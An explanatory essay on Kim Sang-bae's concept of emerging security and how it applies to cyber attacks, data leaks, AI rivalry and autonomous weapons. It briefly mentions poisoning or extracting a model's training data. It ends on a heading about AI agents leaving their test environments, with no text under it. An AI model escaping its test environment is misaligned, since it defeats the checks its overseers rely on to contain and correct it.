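# Kim Sang-bae's concept of emerging security and its application to AI and new technologies

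## What Kim Sang-bae means by emerging security

Emerging security (신흥안보, *sinheung anbo*) is a concept from South Korean international relations. It covers dangers that begin as small, everyday safety problems, such as an infection or a hacked computer, and grow until they threaten a whole country. Kim Sang-bae, a professor at Seoul National University, has worked on it with Korean colleagues since about 2016. Kim argues that very different dangers grow in the same way, by crossing thresholds of quantity, linkage between issues, and geopolitics. He also argues that governments have to respond to them differently than they would to a hostile army.

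Kim came to the subject through computers and networks. His slides for a lecture on digital hegemony, *변화하는 국제정치와 디지털 패권의 미래* (Kim, 2024), list five main books. The 2007 book is about standards competition and Japan's computer industry. The 2010 and 2014 books set out a network theory of world politics. The 2018 book is about cyber security, and the 2022 book is about the rivalry between the United States and China over digital technology. Kim received his doctorate from Indiana University in 2000 and has taught in Seoul since 2003. He has directed his university's centre for research on future warfare since 2019, and he was president of the Korean Association of International Studies in 2022.

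The title of Kim's 2018 book, *Virtual Spear and Mesh Shield*, plays on an old story about a merchant who sold a spear that no shield could stop and a shield that no spear could pierce. Kim (2023) explained in *사이버 안보의 진화* that in cyber security the spears are invisible and very numerous, and the shield is a net full of holes. He added that as cyber attacks multiplied, they also changed in kind, from hacking to disrupt a system to attacks connected with international politics, the economy and military affairs.

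### The term and its origin

Kim explained the term in a lecture in Tokyo on 22 April 2023. The Sekiguchi Global Research Association (SGRA), a research network there, published the lecture in Japanese and Korean in *新たな脅威・新たな安全保障* (2023) ("New threats, new security"). Kim takes the idea of emergence from complexity theory, the study of systems with many interacting parts, and he thinks dangers can behave like these systems. Such a system looks chaotic up close, but as its parts multiply and connect, they organise themselves and form a large-scale pattern that nobody designed. Kim's examples are the large mound that tiny ants build, a flock of birds that seems to move in coordination without a leader, and fractals.

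Korean natural scientists translate emergence as *changbal* (창발), but Kim chose *sinheung* (新興), an ordinary word for whatever is newly on the rise. A reader who meets *sinheung anbo* without an explanation will probably misread it as "new security". The Japanese text of the lecture mostly uses a phrase with that meaning. Kim Woong-hee of Inha University, who moderated the forum, recalls much argument over what to call its theme before the organisers settled on the English words written in Japanese script.

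A risk does not have to be new to count as an emerging security issue. Lim Eun-jung of Kongju National University, who has worked on the concept with Kim's team, told the SGRA forum that energy security did not appear suddenly and had been a priority in both world wars. She said the team wants to stress the process by which a risk below the surface grows as it connects with other issues.

The English word "security" covers both a lock on a door and the defence of a nation, but Korean has several words for this range of meanings. *Anjeon* (안전) is everyday safety, *boan* (보안) is the protection of an institution or organisation, and *anbo* is for matters in which, as Kim puts it, a national community lives or dies. The Korean term for emerging security therefore describes how a question of *anjeon* for a few people becomes a question of *anbo* for everyone.

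Kim also says that the Korean term came before the English one. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, he says, East Asian social scientists usually took a concept from the West and found a word for it in their own language, but his group devised *sinheung anbo* first and then matched it with the English label "emerging security". This is believable for the compound term but only partly true of the ideas behind it, since emergence came from complexity theory and Kim describes *sinheung* as his translation of it.

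The publications fit a date of 2016. Kim published an article that year on emerging security and meta-governance (the coordination of different ways of governing) in the journal of the Korean Political Science Association. A collective volume followed in November, *신흥안보의 미래전략* ("Future strategies for emerging security"), which later Korean work cites under Kim's name. Its subtitle presents the book as going beyond the theory of non-traditional security. The scheme already covered more than technology, since the volume includes a contribution by the political scientist Shin-wha Lee on international migration and the refugee crisis (Lee 2016). Kim said in April 2023 that the work had gone on for seven or eight years or more, which puts its beginning in 2015 or 2016 at the latest.

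Kim counts about twenty researchers in South Korea who now work on emerging security, and he thinks they have talked about it so much lately probably because of Covid-19. The term also appears in *세계질서의 재편과 신한반도체제*, a 2021 report from the Korea Institute for National Unification (KINU), which has a diagram of how emerging security risks change.

English-language searches for "emerging security" also turn up work that uses the term differently. *초연결사회 보안환경 변화에 따른 취약요인 및 대응방안* (Hong, Cho and Cho, 2019) uses it to translate a different Korean term, *sinanbo* (신안보), which does mean "new security". *Study on Emerging Security Threats and National Response* (Bae and Jeong, 2023) links emerging threats to an expansion of non-traditional ones, the older framework that Kim wants to leave behind.

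### Seven areas

Kim told the Tokyo audience that his current research fell into about seven areas. He numbered only the first aloud and let the others run together, so the exact divisions are partly a matter of interpretation. The most natural division is this:

- health, which Covid-19 brought to everyone's attention
- the environment, including abnormal weather and air pollution
- large natural disasters, such as South Korea's wildfires and floods
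- energy, especially nuclear risk, with a growing interest in renewables
- the economy, where supply chains that people had taken for granted broke down
- cyber security and the protection of data
- society, meaning migration, refugees, population and human rights

Digital technology is therefore one of seven areas, and the supply chain is the area closest to it. Later in the lecture, Kim grouped cyber security with the security problems of new technologies as "digital security" and used it as one of three main examples, along with the pandemic and economic security. The 2023 list has no separate entry for AI, but by December 2024 Kim was describing US-China competition over AI as a case of the emerging security mechanism.

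He insists that the areas are connected, and these connections matter more to him than the list of areas. A health problem can become an economic problem, and an attack on a computer system may really be an attack on a supply chain.

### Non-traditional security

Kim's list would look familiar to most specialists. *An Introduction to Non-Traditional Security Studies* (2016), a textbook from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, covers climate change, resource scarcity, infectious disease, natural disasters, irregular migration, drug trafficking, information security and transnational crime. Kim leaves out drugs and crime and adds supply chains and nuclear energy. Most of the rest is the same, so anything original in his concept of emerging security must lie outside the list.

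Kim objects to the word "non-traditional". Scholars define traditional security as concerning military threats between states and call everything else non-traditional, which doesn't explain what the other issues have in common. They also rank military matters as "high politics" and the other issues as "low politics", which implies that they can wait. Kim asks whether a cannon or a virus is more frightening, and answers that either one can kill you. He keeps the wide range of issues but rejects both the division and the ranking.

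This criticism is somewhat hard on the field. *The Politics and Governance of Non-Traditional Security*, an article in *International Studies Quarterly*, already argues that the rise of non-traditional security involves more than naming new threats, and that scholars had neglected how these issues are governed in practice. Hong (2020), in *비전통 안보의 재조명*, uses the older vocabulary to describe something close to Kim's concern, a return to state-centred thinking since the attacks of 11 September 2001 as military and non-military factors combine. One can therefore see this entanglement without Kim's terms, but he adds a hypothesis about how a small non-traditional issue becomes a traditional security problem.

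### The Copenhagen School

Kim owes more to the Copenhagen School, a group of European scholars who widened the study of security beyond armies and states at the end of the Cold War. Their best-known idea, securitization, is that an issue becomes a security issue when someone speaks of it as a threat and persuades an audience. Choi (2019), in *국제사회의 미래 위기 인식과 그 의미*, a paper for the Asan Institute in Seoul, summarises the theory as the view that a security crisis is less an objective condition than a political discourse through which a society agrees on what endangers it. Kim applied the theory to US-China relations over cyber security in a 2015 study, published a year before his article on emerging security.

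Kim keeps the idea because so many emerging threats lie in the future. It is hard to establish whether a danger is real before it surfaces, so the people who predict it have a great deal of influence over what happens today. They can also exaggerate the threat, which Kim calls hypersecuritization.

What he rejects has mostly to do with time and place. Thirty years ago, he says, talk of new threats ran ahead of events, and now the events are happening. The Copenhagen scholars laid out many issues side by side as "comprehensive security", whereas the task today is to analyse how the issues produce new dynamics within a larger structure. And they were writing about Europe. In Northeast Asia the threat of war is much more pressing, so a theory for the region has to deal with old and new dangers together. Kim's name for that combined view is complex geopolitics. (Comprehensive security has a Japanese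 history too. Suzuki Kazuto of the University of Tokyo told the same forum that the Ohira cabinet had adopted the idea in the 1970s, when the oil shock showed that there were weapons other than nuclear ones.)

The complaint about lists seems fair when applied to the widening of the security agenda. It is less fair to securitization, which is already a theory of how something becomes a security issue. The Copenhagen School attributes that change to speech. Kim adds growth in the number of incidents and in the links between them, which can continue even if nobody speaks of a threat. Yet in the Tokyo lecture he has no name for the case where incidents accumulate and no one calls them a threat, though he has one for the opposite case, where people raise a loud alarm over a modest danger.

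### Human security and Lee Won-deog's objection

Human security focuses on protecting the individual person, whereas older theories focused on protecting the state. Kurusu (2009), in *人間の安全保障研究と国際関係論*, finds growing attention to it among policymakers and academics from the mid-1990s. Lee Won-deog, a specialist in Japanese politics at Kookmin University, studied in Tokyo and knew this literature. At the SGRA forum he said that Japan had debated human security for a long time, and that as far as he knew the University of Tokyo even had a department for it. He had the impression that Japanese scholars had already studied much of what Kim was discussing, and he asked Kim how his concept related to human security.

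Kim conceded that human security is a somewhat earlier concept in the same lineage, but he said that security concepts always depend on context, because people make them with practical policy in mind. Human security developed around the United Nations in the 1990s and 2000s, when the concern was governments that harm their own people. It influenced development aid and the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that outsiders have a duty to act when a state fails its population. An earlier South Korean government had raised human security with North Korea, which did not much welcome it. Emerging security belongs to a different context, in which Covid-19 is prominent.

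Kim then recalled that a member of his team, who had worked hard on human security in the early 2000s, liked to ask why Kim was infringing his copyright. Kim answered that the idea should be "copyleft", free for everyone in the field to share and develop, and the colleague stayed on the team.

The point about context is a weak defence. Every security concept arises from some context, and two concepts that appear decades apart can still mean the same thing. Lee was right about the subject matter, and the copyleft story is more or less an admission of that.

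Emerging security still differs from human security, and Kim's examples show this better than his reply did. He says that nobody discusses national security if influenza infects one or two people, a family or a village, but people do if it infects the whole country. For someone who thinks in terms of human security, a village in mortal danger is already a security problem. A government's persecution of a small minority, with no effect on its neighbours or the rest of its population, is close to a textbook case for human security. On Kim's scheme it might never become a security problem, even though human rights are on his list. Emerging security is the more state-centred idea, since a problem may start with one person but must reach the national level to count.

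Kim later gave a stronger answer to another of Lee's questions, whether emerging security supplements or replaces traditional security. He asked the audience to replace "what" questions, such as whether a matter is a security issue and of which kind, with "how" questions, such as under what conditions it becomes one for them. He gave a practical reason, that the two kinds of security call for different responses. This is also the best reply to Lee's question about what anyone gains by grouping seven familiar kinds of danger under one heading, though the grouping is useful only if the seven do grow by a common mechanism.

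## How a small risk becomes a national security threat

In his Tokyo lecture, Kim set out the three thresholds in a diagram that he admitted was schematic. Much of his theory depends on this diagram, because he thinks that all the new issues in current debates follow the route it shows.

### The three thresholds

Before the quantity threshold, incidents of one kind, such as infections or accidents, pile up and give the people who already deal with them more of the same work. At some point, Kim says, the growing number changes the kind of problem. He takes this from dialectics, a philosophical tradition in which a gradual change in amount can bring a sudden change in kind, as when water gets steadily hotter and then boils. Bae and Jeong, who restate the scheme in English, add that the boundary between small-scale safety and large-scale security collapses at this point, so a government has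 to treat even minor everyday accidents as security matters.

Readers may not recognise this idea in translation. The Korean text of the lecture uses *yangjil jeonhwan* (양질 전환), the conversion of quantity into quality, and other authors write *yangjil jeonhwa* (양질전화). *Yangjil* can also mean "good quality", and the Japanese text of the lecture mistakenly uses the characters for that meaning. *Jeonhwa* is also the everyday word for a telephone, which must be why the phrase "quality telephony" appears in Bae and Jeong's English.

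A problem reaches the linkage threshold when it starts in one field and becomes tied to so many others that existing systems can no longer handle the complexity. Bae and Jeong give the example of climate change, which causes floods and droughts, then water shortages and food crises, and so becomes a food security issue. Kim does not say who takes charge at this stage, but presumably several ministries do, none with authority over the others.

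Great powers are involved once a problem crosses the geopolitical threshold. Bae and Jeong describe this as the point where an emerging issue connects with a traditional one, which gives states grounds to intervene and also starts international cooperation. Kim's examples focus more on conflict. He told the forum that governments in Northeast Asia used to hope that cooperation on soft issues would spill over into hard military ones. He thinks disputes over soft issues can spill over too, starting military disputes that did not exist before. So it is a little unclear whether a problem crosses this threshold when states begin to fight over it or when they merely begin to deal with it.

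The Korean text also describes a looser sequence than a three-stage diagram suggests. Kim writes that a problem goes through the change from quantity to quality "or" spreads by linkage, while the Japanese translation has "also". If Kim meant the Korean wording, a problem may not need to go through both.

### Infection, a hacked computer and a broken supply chain

Kim's fullest example is infectious disease. A flu that spreads from one village to the whole country crosses the quantity threshold, but it is still a disease control problem. It crosses the linkage threshold when it damages the economy and threatens the systems that daily life depends on. Then the great powers step in, governments close their borders, and states compete and quarrel. Kim says this happened with Covid-19.

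The example is persuasive up to its last step, which uses border closures as evidence that the pandemic had become geopolitical. A country can close its border purely as a quarantine measure. New Zealand, for example, shut out friends and rivals alike in March 2020. The quarrel between Washington and Beijing over where the virus came from is better evidence.

Kim uses his own computer as an example. If someone hacks it and it crashes, nobody will discuss national security, but people will if the computer runs an essential national facility. The issue then connects with others, until the leaders of great powers take up cyber security as a matter of diplomacy or alliances. Kim's slides for a November 2022 lecture on cyber security describe a similar escalation in who carries out attacks. Hacking went from a prank to a weapon for terrorists, and state-backed attacks have increased more recently.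 Bae and Jeong use the example of a nuclear power station. An intruder might steal information from it or paralyse its computers, but they think the risk is even greater if the attack is politically motivated terrorism.

In Kim's supply-chain example, people had paid little attention to where everyday goods came from until supplies suddenly stopped during the pandemic, and the inconvenience grew into a debate about national security. Kim says that keeping raw materials, parts and finished products moving in manufacturing has become an important aim of international policy in itself. His main case is semiconductors. Disruption to their supply affects other parts of the economy and the running of the system as a whole, and states already treat it as a geopolitical issue. Kim does not say what accumulates in this example. It could be missed deliveries or years of growing dependence on one supplier,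 and these would need quite different warning systems.

### Why these threats are hard to predict

Kim regards all emerging security threats as "X-events", or extreme events. Planners usually model a danger with a normal distribution, the bell curve on which most outcomes lie near the average, and prepare for whatever falls within 95 or 99 per cent of it. Kim says emerging threats happen outside that range. The most discussed example is the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan. According to Bae and Jeong, the plant's designer allowed only for earthquakes of a strength that was likely within the normal distribution, and then a tsunami of unexpected strength struck.

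The percentages support this less well than they seem to. An event with a one per cent chance of happening in any given year has about a one in three chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of happening at least once over the forty years that a nuclear plant might run. Planners who ignore such an event are accepting a predictable risk, perhaps without noticing. The problem is much harder when the bell curve is the wrong model, because extreme events are then far more likely than it implies, and the historical record may be too short to show this.

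X-events are also hard to reconcile with the quantity threshold. The Fukushima disaster began with a single earthquake and tsunami, and no series of small accidents led up to it. Kim offers a possible answer near the end of the lecture, where he says that processes under the surface may suddenly erupt as an X-event. The build-up would then be hidden. This works for Fukushima if weaknesses had built up, such as emergency generators in basements that could flood, but counting incidents would not have helped detect them.

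Another source of uncertainty is what Kim calls non-human actors. Traditional security planners assume an enemy who means to do harm and work out how to respond. Biological and computer viruses have no such intentions, but Kim says they have capacities of their own and actively help create the threat. His 2022 slides list computer viruses, malware, hijacked "zombie" PCs, advanced persistent threats, ransomware and Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The slides also refer to actor-network theory, a sociological approach that counts objects as well as people among the causes of events.

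The items on that list are not much alike. Nobody wrote the flu virus, but people did write Stuxnet, and an "advanced persistent threat" is usually a patient team of human intruders. The better argument is that authors can lose control of their programs, which may spread further than they wanted. According to the same slides, the victims are also hard to tell apart, and the damage may reach the attacker as well. A threat of retaliation cannot deter a biological virus, and it deters a program's author only if someone can identify them.

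Kim attributes much of this escalation to complexity. He says older threats belonged to simple systems, where an effect could be traced to its cause, while emerging threats belong to complex systems, where cause and effect are hard to tell apart. Rumours make things worse, as they did with Covid-19 and radiation. This all seems right, but it also creates a problem for his own diagram. If causes are so hard to isolate, it must also be hard to show that rising numbers led to linkage, or that linkage brought in the great powers.

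### Nexus and reduction

In 2022 Korean researchers began a project they call "emerging security 2.0". Kim explained that their earlier work belonged to a period when globalisation was deepening, but that geopolitics has since returned. Threats still arise by themselves from below, but wars and great-power competition interfere with the process, and states respond more actively. He suggested calling this phase "emerged emerging security", though he admitted that the name might sound like wordplay.

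One addition to the original scheme is the nexus, a standing connection between security issues. In that scheme, a crisis grows until it crosses a threshold. Kim says that when several issues form a nexus, the conditions for a crisis change and the threshold falls, so the next crisis starts more easily. He sees this in health, digital security and supply chains. For example, if hospitals come to depend on networked records and on medicines from a few foreign factories, an outbreak they could once have managed might overwhelm them when it coincides with a cyber attack or a late shipment.

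The other addition is reduction, in which the mechanism works from the top down. A war, or a struggle for supremacy between great powers, can activate dormant risks in the structure. Kim thinks this feedback may be much stronger in Northeast Asia than in any other region.

Suzuki Kazuto, who spoke after Kim at the forum, described two cases that fit reduction well, although he did not use the term. In 2010 China stopped exporting rare earths to Japan, which needed them for hybrid cars and bought 90 per cent of its supply from China. In 2019 Japan tightened export controls that affected South Korea's semiconductor industry, which relied on Japanese materials such as hydrogen fluoride. Suzuki said frankly this was a response to the dispute over Koreans forced to work for Japan in wartime. In both cases, a political quarrel turned a long-standing dependence into a security problem.

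### Measurement, order and circularity

Neither Kim nor his discussants in Tokyo raised the difficulties that follow. They appear when one compares the examples with the diagram.

Kim does not give a value for any of the thresholds. Flu in a village is below the quantity threshold and flu across the country is above it, but he does not say where in between the line falls. Individual fields do have usable figures. For example, an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person on average, and a hospital has a known number of beds. But the scheme has no rule for deciding when figures like these make a problem a matter of national security. Without such a rule, an observer can tell that a problem has crossed the threshold only because people already treat it as a national security matter.

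The threshold has no stated value, and the nexus makes this problem worse because it can also move the threshold, which makes the threshold compatible with any outcome. If a small outbreak causes a crisis, one can say that a nexus had lowered the threshold, and if a large outbreak doesn't, one can say that the threshold was higher than anyone thought.

The hacked computer raises a question about order. Kim describes the example in terms of growing quantity, but a computer that controls a power grid matters because of what it controls, and one is enough. His 2022 slides mention a much better example, the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker hijacks many ordinary computers and uses them to flood a target with traffic. One hijacked computer has little effect, but enough of them will shut down a website by exceeding the amount of traffic it can handle, and that amount is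 the quantity threshold.

Kim could reply that the power grid's computer starts close to the linkage threshold because it already has so many connections. The "or" in the Korean text would allow this. But quantity, linkage and geopolitics would then be three factors that can turn a risk into a security problem, separately or together, rather than stages. That claim is weaker than the one in the diagram, but probably more accurate.

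Bae and Jeong nearly concede the point. They say that issues may escalate step by step, but that escalation is likely to be more abrupt between countries already in geopolitical conflict. Northeast Asia, the region Kim most wants to explain, has several such pairs of countries. So the step-by-step sequence may be least common in the region he designed the theory for.

Reduction also creates a circularity problem, because geopolitics becomes both a cause and an outcome. A feedback loop can be a sound explanation if its parts can be measured separately. Melting sea ice, for example, exposes dark water, which absorbs more heat and melts more ice, and scientists can measure the ice and the temperature independently. Kim would need a measure of rivalry that does not depend on the issue he is trying to explain. The United States and China were already fighting bitterly over trade and technology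 before Covid-19, so their quarrels in 2020 may show that the virus crossed the geopolitical threshold, or that the two countries extended an existing rivalry to a new subject.

One way to separate the two is to look at countries that were not rivals. In March 2020 Germany restricted exports of masks and other protective equipment, and Switzerland protested. That a shortage caused friction between friendly neighbours is some evidence that the upward route exists. It is much weaker evidence for the last threshold, because the friction soon passed.

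### An application to economic security in Europe

In *신흥안보로서의 경제안보 형성 과정과 유럽연합의 전략적 대응* (2022), Kim Hyun-jung of Dong-A University applied the three-stage model to economic security and the European Union. The study finds economic security problems in four areas: monopolies over technology and industry, information leaks through means such as industrial espionage, the stable supply of resources and energy, and pressure on global supply chains. It relates these to four types of risk, classified by whether the danger is gradual or sudden and limited or unlimited. Kim Hyun-jung considers economic issues very likely to emerge as security problems because they connect easily with issues in other fields.

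The study is more specific than the Tokyo lecture about what to watch. Its abstract stresses the critical point at which quantity turns into quality, but gives no level of dependence, leakage or shortage at which that happens. For supply-chain pressure, at least, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes an index, measured in standard deviations from its average. A researcher could propose a threshold on that index and check it against the dates when governments began to speak of economic security.

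Kim Hyun-jung explains the emergence of economic security in Europe through the outbreak of war between Russia and Ukraine. European countries had bought Russian gas for decades, and for most of that time most of their governments treated it mainly as commerce. The invasion changed that almost at once. This shift looks more like reduction than a rise through three stages, so the case supports the later version of the theory better than the original one.

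### Lee's questions and the "how" answer

Borrowing terms from economics, Lee Won-deog asked whether emerging security was a complement to traditional security or a substitute for it. He also asked whether the total amount of danger is growing or a fixed amount is being distributed differently.

Kim said he hears both questions very often. Rather than choose between the options, he called for a change in the theory of knowledge behind them. He describes modern social science as positivist, meaning that it reduces a complicated world to a simple framework and looks for causes and effects among a few variables. That approach suits a threat from an enemy, but for emerging security he wants a "post-positivist" approach, which studies how a whole situation fits together and works. He therefore asks how, and under what conditions, something becomes a security issue.

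On this view, today's emerging issues already existed when military security dominated everyone's thinking. Kim says that their share has grown, and that conditions have changed so that these issues can become security problems and connect with military ones. He adds that this pattern can disappear again. The growing share does not answer Lee's question about total danger, because a share can grow while the total falls.

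Listing in advance the conditions under which a small risk becomes a national security threat would be a form of prediction. Kim stops short of that because he thinks the variables are too entangled to separate. His scheme therefore cannot be used to predict which of two risks will emerge first or how likely either is. A health minister facing a flu outbreak, for example, cannot use it to find out whether the outbreak will remain a health problem. The scheme does give the minister three things to watch: the number of cases, the other systems that are starting to fail, and what rival governments are saying.

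Lee's question about whether the two kinds of security are complements or substitutes also matters for budgets, which the "how" answer does not address. If they are substitutes, a government can pay for epidemic control out of the defence budget and be no less safe. If they are complements, spending on one makes the other more valuable, and cutting the army to pay for vaccines would be a mistake.

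## How AI, data and autonomous systems fit the scheme

None of Kim's three worked examples in Tokyo was about AI. His views on it are spread across a lecture on cyber security, an article on economic security and two sets of slides, which date from November 2022 to December 2024. Cyber security is the best place to start because Kim describes every step there, and data theft, AI and autonomous weapons appear in that account as later developments.

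### Cyber attacks

*The Evolution of Cyber Security* (Kim, 2023) begins with hackers and terrorists, whose attacks grew in number and variety until governments were discussing war. According to Kim's November 2022 slides, an attacker in July 2009 used about 270,000 hijacked computers to knock out 23 websites, including those of South Korea's presidential office and the US Treasury. South Korea's intelligence service traced the attack to North Korea. If that is right, a hostile state was behind it from the start, so the attack was already geopolitical when it reached this scale.

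Kim traces the linkages through attackers' goals. Ten or fifteen years ago, he says, the attacks that mattered in international politics hit national infrastructure, public institutions, banks and the media. Attackers then went after trade secrets, confidential data and money, using ransomware and stealing cryptocurrency. During the pandemic they broke into online meetings and tried to steal vaccine research. Scholars sort attacks by who carries them out (a state, a group or an individual) and by purpose (destruction, disruption or theft), but Kim thinks these categories now overlap. For example, many people blame North Korea for the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, which would make it both a bank robbery and an act of state.

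This history doesn't quite fit the scheme, since it starts with national infrastructure and moves towards ordinary crime. The links multiply, but the danger doesn't obviously grow from small to large.

Kim has more evidence for the last step. He says states used to hide behind private hackers but now take the lead. In July 2021 President Biden warned that cyber attacks could lead to a real war, and in the same month NATO condemned China's cyber activities for the first time. Kim also discusses the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, which had made a comedy about the assassination of Kim Jong-un. President Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism" and promised a proportional response, and the United States put economic sanctions on North Korea, turning an attack on a film company into a dispute between two governments.

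### Data

A data leak usually begins as one organisation's problem. Kim Jun-yeon and Park Kang-min (2024), in *인공지능(AI)과 신흥기술안보, 그리고 데이터안보* ("AI, emerging technology security and data security"), open with a leak at Samsung Electronics. Within 20 days of being allowed to use ChatGPT, engineers in the semiconductor division had given it source code to check for errors, code for finding faulty equipment, and the transcript of a meeting. They had in effect handed confidential material to another company, which was bad for Samsung but not a national emergency.

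Data has a more convincing quantity threshold than most of Kim's subjects. A spy can learn very little from one jogger's route, but in 2018 people noticed that a map of the combined routes of everyone using the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases. Kim comes close to this point when he says that spies used to look for hidden information in "small data" and now analyse large amounts of open information.

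The linkages in his slides often involve business deals. In 2018 the United States stopped Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company, from buying the money-transfer firm MoneyGram. In 2019 it ordered a Chinese games company to sell Grindr, a dating app for gay men. Kim doesn't explain why a dating app is a security matter. Presumably a foreign government that knew which officials used it could blackmail them.

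Kim's main case is the dispute over Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, which he discusses in a 2022 article for *Trade & Security*, the journal of KOSTI, a South Korean institute for export controls. Kim says the dispute began as competition over technology, then became about cyber security and finally about data. The US government argued that hidden "back doors" in Huawei's equipment would let data out of the country, and it pressed its allies to stop buying from the company. In August 2020 it announced the Clean Network, a plan to keep Chinese technology out of everything from phone apps to undersea cables. China responded a month later with its own data security initiative.

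Kim asserts the linkage and the geopolitics here, but his account begins with a Chinese company that was ahead in 5G, not with an accumulation of small leaks. He writes that the United States used national security as a pretext to hold the company back. If so, the case fits reduction, or hypersecuritization, better than it fits a small risk growing from below.

### AI

Kim addresses AI most plainly in his December 2024 slides, where he applies the emerging security mechanism to the contest for supremacy in AI. He divides this contest into competition over technology, norms and arms.

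In this use of the scheme, rivalry between states is what grows, whereas in Kim's other examples a danger grows and the rivalry comes at the end.

It is also unclear what the quantity is. It could be small harms, such as leaks and faked videos. But earlier in the same slides, Kim applies *yangjil jeonhwa*, his phrase for the turning of quantity into quality, to a comparison of the United States and China by research spending, numbers of researchers, scientific papers and patents. He finds that China broadly has the quantity and the United States the quality, and asks whether China can turn its quantity into quality. If the quantity is papers and patents, the scheme describes how a country becomes powerful and doesn't require an accident.

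Kim does describe dangers from AI elsewhere, mainly from its use by attackers. In 2022 he noted that attackers could use AI to spread viruses quickly and indiscriminately, and he wondered what would happen if an AI system developed a virus. He expected cyber weapons that would find and repair their own weaknesses and might even strike back autonomously. Defenders also use AI to spot unusual activity and predict attacks. More and faster attacks are an increase in quantity in the ordinary sense, so this part of his account of AI fits the original scheme best.

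The linkages depend partly on how governments describe AI. Kim says the United States, China and the European Union variously raise concerns about social safety, economic security, regime stability, military security and human security. He thinks these differences could themselves cause conflict. The United States has acted against Chinese facial recognition companies and TikTok, for example, and China restricts ChatGPT. When an attack on a power grid shuts down hospitals, the failure of one system causes the failure of another, but a video app can become a security issue through securitization alone.

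Kim has plenty of evidence that AI is already geopolitical. He points to export controls, American efforts to put AI on the agenda of the G7 and NATO, and the rival Global AI Governance Initiative that China announced in October 2023. He also gives chips a large role, arguing in the KOSTI article that a country one or two generations behind in chips will also fall behind in AI, and then in industries such as self-driving cars. This evidence shows that states compete over AI, but not that an accumulation of small AI problems led them to do so.

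### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person deciding each time. The small-scale risk in Kim's lecture is that an enemy hacks such a weapon and turns it against the side that deployed it. He adds that bugs alone can cause an accident, because software grows more complicated as it gets longer. In his slides, he calls this a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that a complex system produces during ordinary operation.

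The slides sort the weaknesses into three groups. Some are in the machine, such as faulty code. Some lie between the machine and its operator, who may be looking at a falsified screen. Others are in people, whom an enemy can mislead or demoralise with false information. Kim worries especially about attacks on a weapon's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

Kim links these weapons to cyber, electronic and space warfare, and links cyber warfare to nuclear weapons. He says Cold War nuclear systems were partly analogue and networks now connect them, so a successful hack could do more damage. On the geopolitical side, he describes an AI arms race and asks whether an international order based on nuclear weapons might give way to one based on AI.

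Kim's account contains all the pieces of the scheme, but they don't quite form a sequence. His discussion of accidents covers only the danger to friendly forces. To complete the upward route, a malfunction would have to set off a wider conflict, for instance if a patrol drone fired across a border by mistake and the other side took it for an attack. This is plausible, especially between North and South Korea. However, Kim also lists AI-equipped autonomous weapons as a military security issue, alongside quantum technology and hypersonic missiles. Armies buy autonomous weapons to fight other armies, so these weapons are a matter of national security before anything goes wrong with them.

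Yoon Jeong-hyun, a researcher at the Institute for National Security Strategy in Seoul, objects that autonomous weapons may be unable to tell soldiers from civilians. In *인공지능과 국가안보* ("AI and national security", 2024), Yoon adds that letting a machine decide who lives may violate human dignity. This objection doesn't depend on an incident growing into something larger. On this view, one wrongful killing is already serious, though Kim's scheme would count it as a small incident.

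### Three meanings of emerging technology security

In the 2024 slides, Kim lists "emerging technology security" (신흥기술 안보) as one branch of AI technology security, alongside data security, cyber security, "cognitive" security and the security of "post-human" technology. He does not define the term there. Korean and Japanese writers on the subject have at least three different concerns: harm from the technology itself, dependence on foreign suppliers, and military advantage.

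Kim Jun-yeon and Park, of the Software Policy and Research Institute in South Korea, write mostly about harm. They take their mechanism from evolutionary economics instead of complexity theory. New technologies and new combinations of them appear (variation). People, companies and states copy and spread them (propagation), and society keeps some and drops others (selection). The same process produces both useful inventions and new threats, so a country can't have the inventions without some of the threats.

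Their mechanism explains where new risks come from, which Kim's does not, and it allows for risks that die out, whereas Kim's diagram mainly follows the ones that succeed. Unlike Kim's, it has no geopolitical stage. The two main threats they identify are loss of trust in evidence, because of deepfakes and automated accounts, and the possibility that a few people will use AI systems to steer a democracy's decisions. They report that bots produced about 47 per cent of online traffic in 2022, but such totals normally include harmless programs, such as those search engines use to index websites.

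They are also more specific about AI as a technology. Attackers can corrupt the data that a model learns from, or extract some of that data from the finished model. Developers build on open-source code and rent computers from cloud companies, so when something fails it is hard to tell whose part failed. Their explanation of "accidental autonomy", which means that people don't understand what an automated system is doing, is weaker. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots did not understand the software that caused it to crash. But that software was a conventional control program that did not learn from data, so the example shows a problem with automation in general.

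Much of what Suzuki told the forum about Japan was mainly about dependence. The national security strategy that Japan adopted in December 2022 adds technology to the usual four instruments of state power: diplomacy, intelligence, military force and the economy. It aims to make Japan less reliant on others and to make others rely on Japan for things they cannot easily get elsewhere. Suzuki remarked that this brings the new issues back into the language of traditional security and that Kim's account might differ, which it does. Suzuki describes a top-down process in which a government looks at the world, decides which technologies it needs and tells companies what they may buy.

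Suzuki also described how the United States uses technology controls for military advantage. It restricts China's access to advanced chips to limit China's armed forces, which he called a traditional aim pursued by non-traditional means. American rules cover foreign products that contain American technology, but he said Japan and the Netherlands make some chip-making equipment without it. Washington therefore had to ask them to adopt controls too, and Japan put 23 more items under export control. AI makes such controls harder to design because it is a typical dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. Many Japanese universities refuse money from the defence ministry, and Suzuki said some people blame this for the decline of Japanese science.

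Yoon combines all three meanings by treating AI as both a means of threat and a thing to protect. Protecting it is a matter of "technology sovereignty", or whether a country can get the core technology it needs to keep innovating. As a threat, AI makes weapons more capable in war. In peacetime, generative AI can produce disinformation, and private companies develop it largely beyond the control of governments. Yoon's examples include a fake video of President Zelensky surrendering and a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, after which, Yoon says, the S&P 500 share index fell by 30 points.

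Keeping the meanings apart helps because a policy for one may do nothing for another. The engineers at Samsung gave their code to an American company, so a rule against Chinese suppliers would not have stopped them. A Korean chatbot would have reduced South Korea's dependence on foreign technology, but it could have leaked the code too. If the chatbot had been Chinese, the same few pages of code would probably have quickly become a national security matter. That depends on who receives the data and has little to do with the thresholds of quantity and linkage.

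### The AI agents that left their test environments

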